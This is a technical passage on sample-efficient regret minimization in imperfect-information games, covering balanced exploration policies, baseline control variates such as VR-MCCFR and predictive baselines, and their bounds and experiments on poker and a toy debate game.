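The difference between the two sampling policies can grow quickly with depth. For example, a game might begin with ten turns of two moves each, where one move stays on the main line and the other leaves for a side line that has a single information set at turn eleven. If the main line leads to 990 information sets at that turn, there are 1,000 in all. Uniform play stays on the main line through all ten turns in one of every 1,024 games on average, so the sum for a policy that always stays is $990\times1{,}024$, or about a million. Balanced play stays on it in 99% of games, and the sum is 1,000 for every policy.

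### The balanced strategy of 2020

Farina and colleagues introduced the balanced strategy for outcome sampling. Let $m(x,a)$ be the number of final moves the learner could still reach by making move $a$ at information set $x$, with $m(x,a)=1$ if $a$ is itself a final move. The strategy plays

$$w(a|x)=\frac{m(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}m(x,a')}.$$

This policy gives every sequence of the learner's moves a probability of at least one over the total number of final moves. This is because the counts at $x$ add up to no more than the count of the move that led to $x$. Each factor in the reach probability is therefore at least $m(x,a)$ divided by the count for the previous move, and in the product all counts cancel except the first and the last.

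The guarantee helps most when some lines of play end early. If a player can stop or continue at each of 20 turns, there are 21 possible final moves. Under uniform play, each choice at the last turn occurs about once in a million games, while the balanced strategy gives each final move a probability of 1/21.

However, balancing doesn't always reduce the largest weight. If the debater with two openings has a choice of two statements at its second turn, uniform play produces each sequence with probability 1/4, so no weight exceeds 4. The balanced strategy produces each sequence that starts with the first opening with probability 1/20, which gives it a weight of 20. Balancing therefore makes estimates noisier in the small part of the tree in order to collect more data in the large part.

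In the example debate with three statements per side, every statement has the same number of continuations, so the balanced strategy is the same as uniform play.

### One policy for each turn

A policy that balances the last turn can be unbalanced at earlier ones. Suppose one opening leads to nine information sets at turn 2 and nine at turn 3, and another leads to one at turn 2 and 91 at turn 3. To balance turn 3, the learner must use the first opening in only 9% of games. The sum of ratios at turn 2 can then reach $9/0.09=100$, although that turn has only ten information sets.

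Bai and colleagues therefore define a separate balanced exploration policy for each turn. Write $N_h(x)$ for the number of the learner's information sets at turn $h$ that can follow $x$, and $N_h(x,a)$ for the number that can follow move $a$ at $x$. The balanced policy for turn $h$ is

$$\mu^{\star,h}(a|x)=\begin{cases}N_h(x,a)/N_h(x)&\text{at turns before }h,\\1/A&\text{at turn }h\text{ and later.}\end{cases}$$

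When every information set has the same number of moves, the policy for the last turn is the balanced strategy of 2020. To compute these policies, the learner must know which information sets can follow which moves, but not the rewards or anyone else's probabilities. Bai and colleagues consider this requirement mild because one pass over the tree gives all the necessary counts.

The policies have what the paper calls the balancing property. Let $X_h$ be the number of the learner's information sets at turn $h$. If one adds up the ratios for all information sets $x$ and moves $a$ at that turn, the total is the same for every policy $\mu$:

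$$\sum_{x,\,a\ \text{at turn}\ h}\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\,\Big/\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)\;=\;X_hA.$$

The proof works backwards from turn $h$. The balanced policy makes each move there with probability $1/A$, and the probabilities of $\mu$ at an information set add up to 1. The moves at each information set therefore contribute $A$ times the ratio for the move that led there. All the information sets behind the same earlier move $a$ at $x$ share that ratio, and there are $N_h(x,a)$ of them. The ratio contains the factor $\mu(a|x)\,N_h(x)/N_h(x,a)$, so multiplying by the number of information sets gives

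$$N_h(x,a)\cdot\frac{\mu(a|x)\,N_h(x)}{N_h(x,a)}=\mu(a|x)\,N_h(x).$$

The count $N_h(x,a)$ cancels. Summing over the moves at $x$ leaves $N_h(x)$ times the ratio for the move before $x$. The counts for all information sets that follow that earlier move add up to the move's own count, so the sum has the same form one turn earlier. Repeating this step back to the start of the game leaves $A$ times the number of information sets at turn $h$, which is $X_hA$.

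Bai and colleagues also give a shorter proof, which uses an imaginary opponent. After each of the learner's moves, this opponent picks the learner's next information set $x$ with probability proportional to $N_h(x)$. Let $p^\star(x_h)$ be its contribution to the probability of reaching $x_h$. The counts cancel along the path, so for every information set and move at turn $h$,

$$p^\star(x_h)\cdot\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)=\frac{1}{X_hA}.$$

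A learner that plays the balanced policy against this opponent therefore visits every pair equally often. For any other policy $\mu$, the products $p^\star(x_h)\,\mu_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)$ are the probabilities of visiting each pair at turn $h$, so they sum to 1. Multiplying this sum by $X_hA$ gives the balancing property.

### Balanced CFR plays extra games

The more direct use of these policies is to sample from them. Balanced CFR, a form of outcome sampling, updates a player by playing $H$ games per round, one for each of the player's turns. In game $h$, the player follows the balanced policy up to and including turn $h$ and its current policy afterwards, while the opponent follows its current policy throughout. The algorithm uses that game only to update the information set visited at turn $h$.

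For the first debater in the example, a round looks like this:

| Debate | First statement | Second statement | Third statement | Turn to update | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balanced | Current policy | Current policy | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Balanced | Balanced | Current policy | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | 3 | 64 |

The current policy makes all the later moves, so the estimates have no mismatch factor. The only remaining weight is the one for reaching the information set and making the move there, which is at most $X_hA$.

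The step size cancels even this weight in the policy update. Balanced CFR runs Hedge at each information set with a step size of $\eta\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)$, which is the same for all moves at $x$, and the estimated loss is the observed loss divided by $\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)$. After a defeat, Hedge therefore multiplies the weight of the statement by $e^{-\eta}$, whichever turn the statement belongs to. The cancellation is harmless because multiplying all losses at an information set by the same constant doesn't change which move is best there.

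The two players together need $2H$ games per round, or six in the debate. The guarantee covers the current policies the algorithm maintains, but not the results of the sampled games. Bai and colleagues also proved a guarantee for regret matching in place of Hedge, with an extra factor of $A$ in the number of games.

### Balanced OMD only rescales

Balanced online mirror descent (Balanced OMD) never plays the balanced policies. It plays its current policy, one game at a time, and uses the balanced ones to adjust IXOMD in two places. One is the implicit exploration constant, which now differs from one information set to another:

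$$\tilde\ell_h=\frac{1-r_h}{\mu_{1:h}+\gamma\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}}.$$

Both reach probabilities in the denominator are those of the move played at turn $h$, the first under the current policy and the second under the balanced one.

In IXOMD, a constant of 0.01 lowers a uniform debater's estimates by 4% at the first turn and 39% at the third. With the scaled constant, $\gamma=0.01$ lowers them by about 1% at every turn.

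The scaling improves the trade-off between the bias in the learner's own loss and the overestimate of the comparison policy's loss. With the scaled constant, the bias per game is at most

$$\gamma\sum_{x,a}\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)\,\rho(x)\le\gamma H,$$

because for each turn the products are the probabilities of what would happen if the learner played the balanced policy. IXOMD's limit on the same bias was $\gamma XA$. The overestimate of an entry is at most $\iota/(2\gamma\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h})$ over the whole run. Weighting these limits by the comparison policy's reach probabilities gives the sum in the balancing property, so the total is at most $XA\iota/(2\gamma)$. With the best choice of $\gamma$, bias and overestimate together come to

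$$\sqrt{2HXAT\iota}\quad\text{instead of}\quad X\sqrt{2AT\iota}.$$

This part of the bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{X/H}$, which is about 9.5 in the example debate.

Balanced OMD also adjusts the distance that keeps the new policy close to the current one. It divides the term for each information set by $\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}$, so the effective step size there is $\eta\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}$. Information sets where the estimates can be very large therefore get correspondingly small steps, and a single estimated loss contributes at most $\eta/\gamma$ to the exponent of an update anywhere in the tree. As in IXOMD, an update changes only the information sets visited during the game.

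The full regret bound is of order $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$ up to logarithms, so the number of games needed grows with $X$ rather than $X^2$. For the example debater, however, the number of debates needed to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 falls only from 2.8 billion to 1.8 billion. Balanced OMD's bound has larger constants and an extra power of $H$, which offset most of the gain in such a small game.

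### Balanced transitions

Fiegel and colleagues reduced the dependence on $H$ by building their algorithm around the imaginary opponent. Their version of this opponent, called the balanced transitions, picks the next information set with probability proportional to the total number of the learner's moves in the subtree that starts there. The algorithm then uses one set of transitions for the whole tree, and the number of moves can differ between information sets.

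Balanced FTRL is a follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm. After each game, it chooses the policy that minimizes the total estimated loss plus a penalty on extreme policies. To compute the penalty, it combines the policy with the balanced transitions into a probability distribution over the moves at each turn and measures that distribution's entropy. The true behaviour of the opponent and chance would be ideal for computing the penalty, but the learner doesn't know it, so the algorithm uses the balanced transitions instead. The resulting bound holds against any opponent.

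The implicit exploration constant becomes $\gamma/p^\star(x)$. In the example with two openings, it is $\gamma$ after the first opening and $9\gamma$ at each of the nine information sets after the second. The opponent cannot lead the debate to all nine at once, so each gets less data on average and needs a larger constant to guard against overestimates.

With Shannon entropy, which uses logarithms, an update again touches only the visited path. Tsallis entropy, which uses powers instead, gives a slightly better bound, but each update then requires solving an optimization problem over the whole tree. The bound with Shannon entropy is

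$$R^T\le\left(\sqrt{2\ln A_X}+3\sqrt{2\iota}\right)\sqrt{HA_XT},\qquad\iota=\ln(3A_X/p),$$

where $A_X$ is the learner's total number of moves. For the example debater, $A_X=1{,}092$, and the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 105 million debates. That is one seventeenth of the number for Balanced OMD.

### When the tree is unknown

A learner that meets information sets only by playing can't count what lies behind each move. Adaptive FTRL, from the same paper, estimates the scaling from the games themselves. Whenever a game visits move $a$ at $x$, the algorithm adds

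$$\tilde p(x,a)=\frac{1}{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)+\gamma^t(x,a)}$$

to a running total $\tilde P(x,a)$. Dividing by the learner's own reach probability removes the learner's influence. The total therefore estimates in how many games the opponent and chance would have led to $x$ if the learner had always headed there. The implicit exploration constant for the next game is $\gamma/(1+\tilde P)$, and the algorithm reduces the step sizes in a similar way.

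Suppose that over 10,000 games the opponent and chance would have led to one information set half the time and to another 1% of the time. The totals are then about 5,000 and 100, so the constant is about 50 times as large at the second set. An information set the learner has never visited has a total of zero and doesn't affect the others. The scaling depends on the opponent the learner faced, whereas the balanced transitions depend only on the tree.

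Ignoring logarithmic factors, Adaptive FTRL needs fewer games than IXOMD by a factor of at least the smaller of $X$ and $Y$. In a small game, the logarithmic factors can outweigh this improvement. For the example debater, Adaptive FTRL's bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 46 billion debates, while IXOMD's bound does so after 2.8 billion.

### How many games each method needs

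The table gives, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of games after which the average policies have exploitability at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. It includes Local OMD, the algorithm from the 2023 paper on fixed sampling policies. Local OMD can use a balanced policy for all the games it learns from.

| Algorithm | Games needed | Needs the tree in advance |
|---|---|---|
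| IXOMD | $H^2(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ | No |
| Balanced CFR | $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Balanced OMD | $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Local OMD with balanced sampling | $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Balanced FTRL | $H(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Adaptive FTRL | $H^2(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | No |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | |

If the number of moves varies between information sets, the lower bound has an extra factor of $H$, and Balanced FTRL matches it. If every information set has the same number of moves, the lower bound doesn't have that factor, and Balanced FTRL can still match it by using step sizes and constants that shrink exponentially with depth.

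Kozuno and colleagues, citing the 2009 and 2020 papers, credit ordinary outcome sampling with an exploitability of order $(X\sqrt A+Y\sqrt B)/\sqrt T$ with high probability, the same as IXOMD. Bai and colleagues object that the proof was incomplete because the 2020 paper does not bound the regret on the estimated losses. The analysis of Balanced CFR supplies the missing bound and has a better dependence on $X$ than the rate Kozuno and colleagues give.

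Bai and colleagues also extended Balanced CFR and Balanced OMD to games with more than two players, whose interests need not be opposed. Here the algorithms find a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan from which no player could gain by committing in advance to a different policy. The number of games they must play depends on the largest $XA$ among the players, and Balanced CFR needs more games with each added player.

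### Tests on three small games

Fiegel and colleagues tested four of these algorithms on Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, Leduc poker, which uses six, and liar's dice, also called Bluff. Each player has 12 moves in total in Kuhn poker, 1,092 in Leduc poker (the same number as in the example debate) and 24,570 in liar's dice.

With the step sizes from the theory, the algorithms did barely better than their worst-case bounds. The experimenters therefore searched for the best step size for each algorithm and game, and set the implicit exploration constant to one twentieth of that step size. After this tuning, IXOMD, Balanced OMD and Balanced FTRL lowered exploitability at about the same speed. Adaptive FTRL was a little slower, probably because its step sizes start very large and fall slowly. A modified version with smaller initial steps was slightly better than the others on average, but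 it lacks a tight guarantee.

In liar's dice, the bounds for IXOMD and Balanced FTRL differ by a factor of thousands, but the experiments showed no comparable difference. The bounds describe the hardest games of a given size, in which any information set may matter. The step sizes used in the bounds must be safe in all of those games, while a tuned step size only has to suit one. The ranking in the table is therefore a poor guide to which algorithm will learn fastest in a particular game. But tuning takes many training runs, and measuring exploitability exactly requires the full game, which a learner with trajectory feedback doesn't have.

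These experiments also provide little evidence about balanced sampling, because all the algorithms in them played their current policies and differed only in how they scaled the updates. Farina and colleagues used balanced sampling in all their outcome-sampling experiments and did not compare it with uniform sampling. Lanctot's results for Bluff suggest a possible drawback. Outcome sampling spent many games on bad moves with large subtrees, and a balanced policy would visit those subtrees even more often because it allocates games by subtree size, whether or not good players would ever go there.

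Balancing also leaves the weights large in large games, because a tree with a billion moves can still produce weights of a billion. Fiegel and colleagues expected this to hurt neural networks, which are sensitive to noisy training data, and called for methods that avoid importance sampling. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) develops one and proves that the best policy it produces during training approaches an equilibrium of the game with a regularization term added.

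## Baselines that cancel sampling noise

Balanced sampling limits how large an importance weight can get, but each weight still multiplies the entire result of a game. A baseline is a predicted value for a move. The learner applies the weight only to the difference between the result and this prediction, so a close prediction leaves little noise to amplify.

### Control variates

Baselines are a form of control variate, a standard tool for estimating averages from random samples. Suppose we want the average of a quantity $X$, and each sample also gives a quantity $Y$ whose average $m$ we already know. The adjusted quantity $X-(Y-m)$ has the same average as $X$, because $Y-m$ is zero on average. Its variance is

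$$\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)-2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y).$$

This is lower than the variance of $X$ if the covariance is more than half the variance of $Y$. If $Y$ is only weakly correlated with $X$, the adjustment mostly adds the noise in $Y$.

In poker, $X$ might be a player's winnings in one hand, and $Y$ what a reference player would win on average with the same cards. If the reference player breaks even overall but wins 25 chips on average with these cards, a player who wins 30 chips gets an adjusted result of 5, which removes most of the luck of the deal. Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Baseline*, built control variates from self-play to evaluate players in zero-sum games. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization (VR-MCCFR)*, used control variates during training to make MCCFR's regret estimates less noisy. Policy-gradient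 methods, which people also use to train language models, already subtracted baselines routinely.

### One choice between two moves

Suppose one move is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, and the learner samples each with probability 0.5. The ordinary estimate for the first move is $0.6/0.5=1.2$ when the learner samples it and 0 otherwise. The estimate's average is 0.6, the move's true value, and its variance is 0.36.

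Now let $b(a)$ be a baseline that the learner fixes before it samples. With $\xi(a)$ for the sampling probability and $u(a)$ for the observed value, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat u(a)=\begin{cases}b(a)+\dfrac{u(a)-b(a)}{\xi(a)}&\text{if the learner sampled }a,\\[2ex]b(a)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate for the first move is $0.5+0.1/0.5=0.7$ when the learner samples it and 0.5 otherwise. The average is still 0.6, but the variance falls to 0.01.

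| Baseline | First move: estimate if sampled / if not | Variance | Second move: estimate if sampled / if not | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 1.2 / 0 | 0.36 | 0.8 / 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 for both | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 for both | 0.2 / 1 | 0.16 | −0.2 / 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0 |

A baseline also reduces the noise in the regret estimates. If the policy plays both moves equally often, the first move's true regret is 0.1. Without a baseline, its estimated regret is 0.6 when the learner samples it and −0.4 when the learner samples the other move, so whichever move the learner samples looks better. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate is exactly 0.1 in both cases.

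A bad baseline can increase the variance. Predicting a value of 1 for both moves, for example, more than doubles the variance for the second one. For a move worth $u$ that is sampled with probability $\xi$, the variance is $(u-b)^2(1-\xi)/\xi$, so a baseline $b$ increases it whenever $b$ is further from $u$ than zero is.

This calculation assumes that the learner observes the value of the move exactly. If 0.6 is a probability of winning and the learner sees only a win or a defeat, there is a second source of noise. Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, derive the formula for this case:

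$$\text{Var}\bigl[\hat u(a)\bigr]=\frac{\text{Var}(\text{result after }a)}{\xi(a)}+\frac{1-\xi(a)}{\xi(a)}\bigl(u(a)-b(a)\bigr)^2.$$

A result that is 1 with probability 0.6 has a variance of 0.24, so the first term is 0.48. The total is 0.84 without a baseline, 0.49 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0.48 with a perfect baseline. Almost all the remaining noise comes from what happens after the move. To reduce it, the algorithm also needs baselines for the later choices in the game.

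Baselines do not combine easily with implicit exploration, because adding $\gamma$ to the denominator would pull the average estimate towards the baseline instead of towards zero. For a move with a loss of 0.2, a baseline of 0.5 and a sampling probability of 0.001, $\gamma=0.01$ would give an average estimate of 0.47. The learner would overestimate the loss of a good but rarely sampled move, the error that implicit exploration is supposed to limit.

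### Passing corrected values up the path

VR-MCCFR works back from the end of the sampled game and corrects the value at every choice along the way. Let $\sigma(a|s)$ be the current probability of choice $a$ at position $s$, whether a player or chance makes the choice, and let $sa$ be the position that follows. The corrected values are

$$\hat u(s,a)=\begin{cases}b(s,a)+\dfrac{\hat u(sa)-b(s,a)}{\xi(a|s)}&\text{if the game continued with }a,\\[2ex]b(s,a)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \hat u(s)=\sum_a\sigma(a|s)\,\hat u(s,a).$$

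At the end of the game, $\hat u$ is the result. At every earlier position, the algorithm starts from the corrected value of the next position rather than from the raw result. This step, called bootstrapping, lets a good baseline late in the game reduce the noise in the estimates for all earlier positions. To get a counterfactual value, the algorithm multiplies $\hat u(s,a)$ by $\rho(s)/q(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ is the probability that everyone except the learner contributes to reaching $s$ and $q(s)$ is the probability of sampling $s$. If all baselines are zero, the method is ordinary outcome sampling.

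The estimates stay right on average whatever the baselines are. The algorithm samples $a$ with probability $\xi$, so the average of $\hat u(s,a)$ is

$$\xi\left(b+\frac{\mathbb E[\hat u(sa)]-b}{\xi}\right)+(1-\xi)\,b=\mathbb E[\hat u(sa)].$$

The baseline cancels at this position, and by the same argument at each later position until the end of the game, where the value is exact. The algorithm must fix each baseline before sampling the game, because a baseline that depended on the sampled choices would not cancel.

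Schmid and colleagues illustrate the steps with a hand of Kuhn poker in which player 1 holds the king and player 2 the queen. Player 1 bets. Player 2 calls with probability 1/4, which wins player 1 two chips, and otherwise folds, which wins player 1 one chip. The bet is therefore worth 1.25. The sampling policy picks every move with probability 1/2, and the baselines are 1 for the call, −2 for the fold and 0.5 for the bet. If the sampled game is a bet followed by a call, the corrected value of the call is $1+(2-1)/0.5=3$. The fold keeps its baseline of −2, so the estimated value of the position after the bet is $\tfrac14\cdot3+\tfrac34\cdot(-2)=-0.75$. The corrected value of the bet is then $0.5+(-0.75-0.5)/0.5=-2$.

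If player 2 folds, the same steps give the bet a value of 6. If player 1 checks, the bet keeps its baseline of 0.5. The earlier case and these two have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the estimates average to the correct value, 1.25. But their variance is 8.6, compared with 1.7 without baselines, because the baseline for the fold is three chips too low. With exact baselines of 2, 1 and 1.25, every sampled game would give the bet a value of 1.25.

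In the example debate, baselines also let a defeat change the regrets, which only a win did in the earlier update. Suppose the debater uses a baseline of 0.5 for each of its own statements. The third statement had a sampling probability of 0.4 and a policy probability of 0.5. After a win, its corrected value is $0.5+0.5/0.4=1.75$, and the turn is worth $0.5\times1.75+0.5\times0.5=1.125$. The difference is 0.625, and multiplying it by the reach factor of 10 gives a regret of 6.25.

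| Turn | Regret for the statement made, no baseline: win / defeat | With a baseline of 0.5: win / defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 / 0 | 2.34 / −2.34 |
| 2 | 6.25 / 0 | 3.13 / −3.13 |
| 3 | 12.5 / 0 | 6.25 / −6.25 |

Using a baseline of 0.5 everywhere has the same effect as counting a win as 0.5 and a defeat as −0.5. This helps when the debater wins about half the time. If the debater wins only one in ten of the debates that take this path, the baseline raises the average squared regret at the third turn from 15.6 to 39, and a baseline of 0.1 would be better.

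The debater can correct only for its own statements. To correct for the opponent's replies or for chance, the algorithm needs the probabilities $\sigma$ of those choices to average the corrected values. A program that runs both sides of a poker game has these probabilities, but a learner with trajectory feedback does not.

### Learning the baseline during training

The ideal baseline is the exact value of each move under the current policies. Schmid and colleagues call this the oracle baseline and prove that it removes all variance from the corrected values $\hat u$, so every sampled game gives the same value for a move, however the game continues. But computing it takes a full pass over the tree in each iteration, which sampling is meant to avoid.

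VR-MCCFR instead keeps a running average of the corrected values for each move at each information set. After each visit, it updates the baseline by

$$b\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,b+\alpha\,\hat u.$$

All baselines start at zero, so training begins as ordinary outcome sampling. With $\alpha=0.5$, the latest value counts for half of the average, the one before for a quarter, and so on. Recent values get more weight because the policies keep changing, and old values reflect policies no longer in use. However, the average never becomes very precise. If the values fluctuate independently around a fixed mean, its variance settles at a third of a single value's variance. An ordinary average over all visits would be less noisy but would follow changes more slowly.

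### The experiments in Leduc poker

Schmid and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker, which uses two suits of three cards. Each player pays one chip and receives a private card. After a round of betting, a public card appears, and a second round follows with larger bets. Each round allows at most two bets or raises.

The experiments used a vectorized form of sampling. In each iteration, the algorithm sampled one sequence of public events but updated every information set consistent with that sequence, so it covered all six possible private cards of each player at once. It sampled moves uniformly, and the baselines used $\alpha=0.5$. The experiments compared MCCFR with and without baselines, each with and without the CFR+ rule that resets negative regret totals to zero.

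MCCFR with both baselines and CFR+ reached in one million iterations an exploitability that plain MCCFR needed about 250 times as many iterations to reach. Each iteration with baselines took about twice as long in the experimenters' unoptimized program, so the speedup in computing time was closer to 125-fold. Baselines without CFR+ gave a roughly tenfold speedup.

Schmid and colleagues found that, without baselines, CFR+ performed like plain MCCFR for the first million iterations and fell behind after about ten million. This is probably because CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero, which discards negative errors and keeps positive ones. The regret total of a bad move then hovers above zero, at a level roughly proportional to the variance of the estimates, and the learner keeps playing the move. Reducing the variance shrinks this problem and restores the usual advantage of CFR+.

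To confirm that lower variance was behind the speedup, the experimenters sampled 1,000 alternative games from each information set they visited and measured how much the estimated values varied. The variance stayed about the same throughout training for plain MCCFR, but with baselines it kept falling and ended about a thousand times lower. This fits the 2012 theorem linking lower variance to a better regret bound.

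They also ran the method with the oracle baseline. The oracle baseline did much better than the learned baseline at first, but after a million iterations the two had nearly the same exploitability. So in Leduc poker, a better way of learning the baseline could mainly speed up early training.

A further test tried three reduced versions of the method. The first removed bootstrapping, so it did not pass corrected values up the path. The second used the same baseline for all the moves at an information set, and the third made both changes. All three still beat plain MCCFR, but only by a very small margin. A larger gain required both bootstrapping and a separate baseline for each move.

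This seems to conflict with results from reinforcement learning with a single learner. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found that learned baselines for each move did not reduce variance in common benchmarks compared with a single baseline for each state. They traced the gains reported in earlier papers to details of the code. Davis and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the usual baselines in reinforcement learning reduce only the noise from the choice of the current move, while most of the noise comes from the rest of the game. Similarly, in the example with two moves, replacing a shared baseline of 0.5 with an exact one reduced the variance only from 0.49 to 0.48. Separate baselines make much difference only after bootstrapping reduces the noise from the rest of the game.

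Baselines may also matter less when there are no large weights. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* tests a simpler control variate under external sampling, with the correction applied only to the opponent's sampled moves. The correction made no detectable difference to exploitability in Kuhn or Leduc poker, but the test had only 20 pairs of runs, and the Kuhn data were compatible with anything from a 16% increase to a 24% reduction.

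### A separate baseline for each position

The 250-fold saving depended on the vectorized sampling. Davis and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary outcome sampling, where each game has a single deal of the cards, and the baseline from VR-MCCFR was only modestly better than no baseline. One weakness of that baseline is its use of a single number for all positions in an information set, although their values can be very different.

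In the example debate, the judge might have two equally likely leanings, and a statement might win 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. A single baseline averaged over both leanings is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 in every debate. If the sampling probability is 1/4, this error adds $3\times0.4^2=0.48$ to the variance. Using a separate baseline for each leaning, 0.9 and 0.1, would avoid this added variance.

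Davis and colleagues call this the learned history baseline. It affects only the noise in the estimates. The training program needs access to the hidden information to use it, but each player's policy still depends only on what that player can see.

They compared several baselines in Leduc poker, using CFR+ updates and averaging over 20 runs. A static baseline used the value each move would have if both players always called. With uniform sampling, this baseline and the learned history baseline both did much better than the VR-MCCFR baseline, but the gap was smaller when the algorithm sampled the opponent's moves from the opponent's current policy. For the learned baselines, an ordinary average worked best in these tests, whereas $\alpha=0.5$ worked better with vectorized sampling. Vectorized estimates are less noisy, so the baseline needs less averaging and follows the changing policies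 more closely.

In another test, player 2 had to pay player 1 an extra 100 chips after every game. The payment doesn't depend on the players' actions, so it doesn't change how they should play. Without a baseline, however, the importance weights multiply these 100 chips along with the rest of the result. Any learned baseline gave a large advantage. The VR-MCCFR baseline did relatively well early on because it pools results from many positions and therefore learns the shift quickly.

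### How errors in the baseline add up

Learned baselines are never exact, so Davis and colleagues also bound the variance that their errors cause. For a move $a$ at position $s$,

$$\text{Var}\bigl[\hat u(s,a)\bigr]\le\sum_{(s',a')}\frac{P(s',a')^2}{Q(s',a')}\,\bigl(u(s',a')-b(s',a')\bigr)^2.$$

The sum covers the move itself and every choice that can follow it. $P$ is the probability of reaching the later choice from $a$ under the current policies and chance, and $Q$ is the probability of reaching it from $s$ under the sampling policy.

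If the algorithm samples from the current policies and no baseline is off by more than $e$, the bound is at most $De^2/\xi(a|s)$, where $D$ is the number of choices from $a$ to the end of the game. The variance then grows only in proportion to the remaining length of the game. If the sampling policy differs from the current policies, the weights can still grow exponentially. For example, if a learner always plays the same one of four moves but samples all four uniformly, a baseline error of 0.1 ten of its own turns later contributes as much as an error of about 100 at the current turn.

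### The predictive baseline and zero variance

The predictive baseline estimates values under the next iteration's policies, which a running average can't do well because it reflects past policies. As the algorithm works back from the end of the game, it updates the regrets at each position and uses regret matching to compute the next policy there. It then evaluates the same sampled game again with the new probabilities and stores these values as the baselines for the next iteration. This requires no extra games, and the work per iteration still grows with the size of the game in the same way.

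Public outcome sampling formalizes the vectorized method that Schmid and colleagues used. It samples only events that both players can see and follows all the hidden possibilities together. Davis and colleagues proved that once it has sampled every ending reachable from a position, the predictive baselines there equal the true values under the current policies. From then on, the corrected value of that position has zero variance whenever the algorithm samples it.

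The proof requires the stored values to stay up to date. The value of a position can change only if a policy changes below it, and policies change only at information sets that the algorithm visits. Public outcome sampling visits all positions in an information set together, so it updates the baselines wherever a policy change affects them. Ordinary outcome sampling visits only one of these positions, but the new policy applies to all of them, so the baselines of the others become outdated.

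Sampling every ending can take a long time. The example debate has 4,096 transcripts, and with uniform play it would take about 36,000 debates on average to see them all. The algorithm can avoid this wait by making one full pass over the tree at the start, or by beginning with a strategy whose values it already knows throughout the tree. The proof also assumes that each ending has a fixed result. If a judge with the same leaning might decide the same transcript differently a second time, one verdict would not establish the transcript's value.

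Davis and colleagues measured the variance of the counterfactual values in Leduc poker under public outcome sampling.

| Baseline | Prediction for each move | Variance during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | High and roughly steady |
| Static | Value if both players always call | About ten times lower than with no baseline, and steady |
| VR-MCCFR | Running average for the information set | Falls |
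| Learned history | Running average for the position | Falls, and is more than ten times lower than with the VR-MCCFR baseline |
| Predictive | Value under the next policies | Falls to zero |

The predictive baseline had only a small advantage in exploitability over the learned history baseline, and only in early iterations, even though its variance went to zero. Once the values are accurate enough, reducing their noise further brings little benefit.

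The guarantee also fails if the results at the end of the sampled games are only approximate. Davis and colleagues tested this case with continual resolving, where a program makes each decision during play by solving a small part of the game. Their version looked three actions ahead and estimated the values beyond that point. The learned history baseline did slightly better than the predictive one. Sampling was not competitive without a baseline, but with one it clearly beat full passes with CFR for the same number of evaluations, and slightly beat full passes with CFR+.

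All these baselines need a stored value for every move at every position or information set, which is impossible in very large games. Xu and colleagues therefore use a neural network as the baseline, following an earlier algorithm called DREAM.

### What a perfect baseline leaves

Outcome sampling differs from full CFR even with the oracle baseline. The baseline makes $\hat u(s,a)$ exact, but the algorithm still multiplies this value by $\rho(s)/q(s)$ when it visits position $s$, and uses zero when it doesn't.

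In the earlier calculation, the first debater's third turn has four candidates, which win with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The current policy and the sampling policy are both uniform, and the opponent contributes a probability of 0.2, so the first candidate's true regret is 0.08. The learner reaches this turn in one of every 80 debates. The table gives the variance of the estimated regret per debate.

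| Method | Variance of the estimated regret |
|---|---|
| Outcome sampling without baselines | 7.35 |
| Exact baselines for the debater's own statements | 1.63 |
| Exact baselines for every choice, following all leanings of the judge together | 0.51 |
| Full CFR | 0 |

With exact baselines for every choice, the estimate is 6.4 in one debate out of 80 and zero in the others. Its standard deviation is 0.71, about nine times the true regret. If there were six turns with ten options each, uniform play would give the last turn a weight of at least 100,000, no matter how good the baselines were.

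The zeros also mean that one debate updates only three of the first debater's 273 information sets, while full CFR updates them all. Davis and colleagues treat the choice of which information sets to visit as a separate source of variance. With exact baselines and public outcome sampling, this choice is the only source left, so the sampling policy can focus on the information sets where an update helps most. Davis and colleagues leave open how to find those sets.

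## Learned value functions in place of importance weights

Many games are too large for a table of regrets or baselines, so a neural network has to learn to predict these numbers from sampled play. Large importance weights do more harm to a network than to a table. Researchers have therefore tried to shrink or drop the weights and rely more on a critic, a learned function that predicts the value of a position or move during training.

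### Why networks suffer more than tables

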